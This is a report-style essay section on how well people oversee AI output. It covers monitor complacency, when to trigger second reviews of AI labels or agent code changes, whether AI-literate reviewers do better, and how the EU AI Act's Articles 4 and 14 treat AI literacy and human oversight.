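Monitors have the hardest time judging themselves, because the system they watch rarely fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research that found complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study it describes, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand.

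The half-hour limit on vigilance that Bainbridge described is an argument for short shifts. But rotation reduces tiredness without changing the expectation that nothing will happen, so a fresh monitor who has seen months of clean results may miss rare errors just as often. Seeding errors in the normal queue, as airports do with projected images of weapons, addresses that problem more directly. Having monitors do the work themselves for part of the week might also protect the skills they need, but this is an inference from the research on lost practice.

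Organisations often leave it to the monitor to ask for a second review. This works only if she doubts the right cases, and in the coding-agent experiment most people who had missed a defect were confident that the code was right. Working with an AI may also change how confident she is. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studied people who worked with an AI that was about 80% confident on average. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, their self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed there, which worsened calibration for the majority who were overconfident to begin with. A monitor who listens to a very confident system could lose some of the doubts that would have led her to ask for help.

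The model's own confidence isn't a safe substitute. Yorke applied a rule that would send any label with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. Across eight set-ups of the same model, all about equally accurate, the rule would have sent between 0.9% and 41% of the labels for review.

Disagreement between set-ups is a better trigger for human review, but it still misses many cases. In Yorke's data, at least one of the eight set-ups disagreed with the others on 24% of the questions. Sending those questions to a person would have caught about 174 of the main set-up's 365 departures from the human labels, or 48%, about twice as many as sending a random 24%. The remaining departures would have been missed because all eight set-ups made the same choice.

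Random second reviews catch very little when flaws are rare. The monitor in the earlier example misses four flawed items in a batch of 1,000. If a colleague rechecks a random 5% of the items he approved, she will come across a missed flaw about once every five batches. Over many batches, this gives a useful, unbiased estimate of how many flaws get through, but each missed flaw has only a 5% chance of being rechecked.

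The most useful triggers for a second review probably come from the work itself rather than from a reviewer feeling unsure. A company could require a second reader whenever an agent changes payment code, removes a test or touches a file that the reviewer has never opened. It could also recheck approvals that a reviewer made much faster than usual, since people in the coding-agent experiment spent about half as long on the defects they missed as on those they caught.

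### Keeping people who know AI

None of this is a reason to exclude AI enthusiasts from oversight. Frequent users can recognise some kinds of machine output that others can't, as the editors who spotted AI-written articles did. They also know which failures to expect. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, which Puppart and Aru cite, clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. However, the clinicians rated their own familiarity, and following a recommendation isn't always a mistake.

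People with a technical background may also learn faster from feedback. When Milička and colleagues told participants after each pair of texts which one a human had written, those who had studied computer science did better than those from the humanities or natural sciences. Without feedback, there was no clear difference. This evidence is weak, because only 11 of the 254 participants had studied computer science.

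A reviewer's speed matters as well as her accuracy. Suppose that one change in ten is flawed. A careful programmer who dislikes AI reviews ten changes a day and catches 70% of the flaws, while a colleague who is fluent with agents reviews 20 and catches half. The first stops 0.7 flaws a day and the second stops one. The faster reviewer is more useful if unreviewed changes go out anyway, but the slower one is more useful if changes wait for review, because she misses a smaller share of the flaws.

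Pairing AI specialists with domain experts is an obvious idea. Suppose half of an agent's flaws are typical AI failures and half are mistakes that only someone with domain skill would notice. An AI specialist catches 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and a domain expert does the reverse. If they work independently, each catches 40 flaws in 100.

| Two independent reviewers | Typical AI failures caught (of 50) | Domain mistakes caught (of 50) | Total |
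|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI specialists | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Two domain experts | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| One of each | 34 | 34 | 68 |

The mixed pair is better than two specialists, but most of the gain over a single reviewer comes simply from having a second reviewer. Mixing would help more if two specialists tended to miss the same flaws, which seems likely.

Working together can undo this. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also found that the bias affects teams. Each reviewer should therefore record a verdict and a probability alone, before any discussion. Otherwise the domain expert may defer to the colleague who "knows AI", even on the half of the flaws that she judges better.

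### AI literacy and oversight in EU law

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers AI literacy and human oversight in separate articles. Article 4 requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do what they can to ensure that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under this article, overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system's output.

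Article 4 began to apply in February 2025. Under the original Act, most duties for high-risk AI systems, including those in Article 14, were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. It also proposed replacing companies' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. A company that needs to know its obligations in December 2026 should check the current text of both articles.

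Article 4 doesn't quite assume that literacy makes people good overseers, because the Act's idea of literacy also covers informed use and awareness of possible harms. But it doesn't require any test of whether training changes what people do. A company could just count completed courses, and the Estonian experiment shows that completing a lesson can do little to change behaviour.

Article 14 comes closer to assuming that awareness of automation bias protects against it. Some evidence supports this. In the flight-simulator study that *Check the box!* describes, people who had learned about automation bias and been told to verify the system did better than those who hadn't. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that instructions can't prevent the bias. These findings can both be right if awareness reduces the bias without removing it, which would also fit the result for the AI-trained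 physicians.

Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on the use of AI in public services and found that both sets call for testing and oversight. The EU documents give providers substantial testing duties but let them choose many of the measures and thresholds. She also cites Green's argument that policies on human oversight often rest on untested assumptions about what reviewers can do. A company could use a seeded-error test to check those assumptions about its own staff.

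Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. This rule could help even if knowing about automation bias made no difference, provided the two people don't make the same mistakes.
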